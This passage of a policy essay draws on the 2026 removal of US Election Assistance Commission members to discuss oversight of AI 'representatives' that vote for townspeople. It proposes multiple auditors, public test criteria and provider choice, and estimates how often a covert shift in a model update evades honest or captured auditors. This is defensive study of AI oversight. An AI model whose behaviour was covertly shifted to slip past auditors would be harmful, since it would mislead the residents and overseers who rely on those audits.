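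The removals did not give the president control of the guidelines, at least for now. Any action by the commission needs three of its four votes, and no more than two members may come from the same party. Without commissioners, staff can keep certifying machines under the existing rules, but they can't change the guidelines or accredit a new laboratory, according to a memo from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026). Michael Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice said the agency could no longer carry out its major responsibilities, according to ABC News' *Trump forces out Election Assistance Commission's final members ahead of the midterms* (2026). The approval of VotingWorks came two months later, so his assessment now looks too pessimistic about certification.

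The Institute for Responsive Government's *Response and Analysis to Election Assistance Commissioners' Removal* (2026) points out that the rule protects bipartisanship but leaves the agency vulnerable to long vacancies. Staff can still decertify a system, but they can't hear the manufacturer's appeal. If a body overseeing AI representatives had similar vacancies, it could remove a model from use and leave the provider with nobody to appeal to. Test standards that couldn't be updated would also go out of date faster for AI than for ballot scanners.

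### Several auditors, public criteria and a choice of providers

One reply is to split approval among several auditors. Suppose three auditors test each update, and two must approve it. A government that controlled one of them could not approve a bad update or block a good one by itself. If each honest auditor has an independent 80% chance of catching a covert shift, the shift gets past three honest auditors about 10% of the time. If one of the three always approves it, this rises to 36%. Requiring all three approvals would reduce that to 4%, but would let the captured auditor veto every update.

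These figures assume that the auditors use different questions and that nobody can dismiss them all at once, as happened to the EAC's commissioners. The town council, the campaigns on each side and a court could each appoint an auditor. Verified Voting (2026) similarly points out that thousands of state and local officials run elections, so removing the federal commissioners did not change who was in charge of the midterms.

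Public criteria make it harder to disguise a political preference as a technical judgment. A good criterion would be neutral on which answer is right. It could require the new version to vote the same way as the old one, within a stated margin, when given the same notes, and require the provider to explain any larger change. A government could still favour this rule because the old version already tended to vote as the government wanted, so the town would also need to check the first version against residents' own ballots. Auditors could publish the criterion in advance and keep the test questions secret until after the vote.

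A choice of providers limits how many representatives any one company can influence, and lets people leave a provider that has given in to official pressure. It offers less protection against a government that can put the same pressure on every provider in the country. A model from abroad would avoid some of that pressure, though its provider might answer to another government. If the town downloaded published weights and ran them on its own computers, the model would be harder to interfere with after the download.

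Letting residents choose their provider can also weaken oversight. The European code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Residents who left a large provider for a small one might therefore move to a model that fewer regulators examine. The town could reduce this risk by setting the same approval test for every provider and keeping a second approved model ready. If a government or a company withdrew the first model a week before the vote, Joan would still have a representative that the town's auditors had tested.
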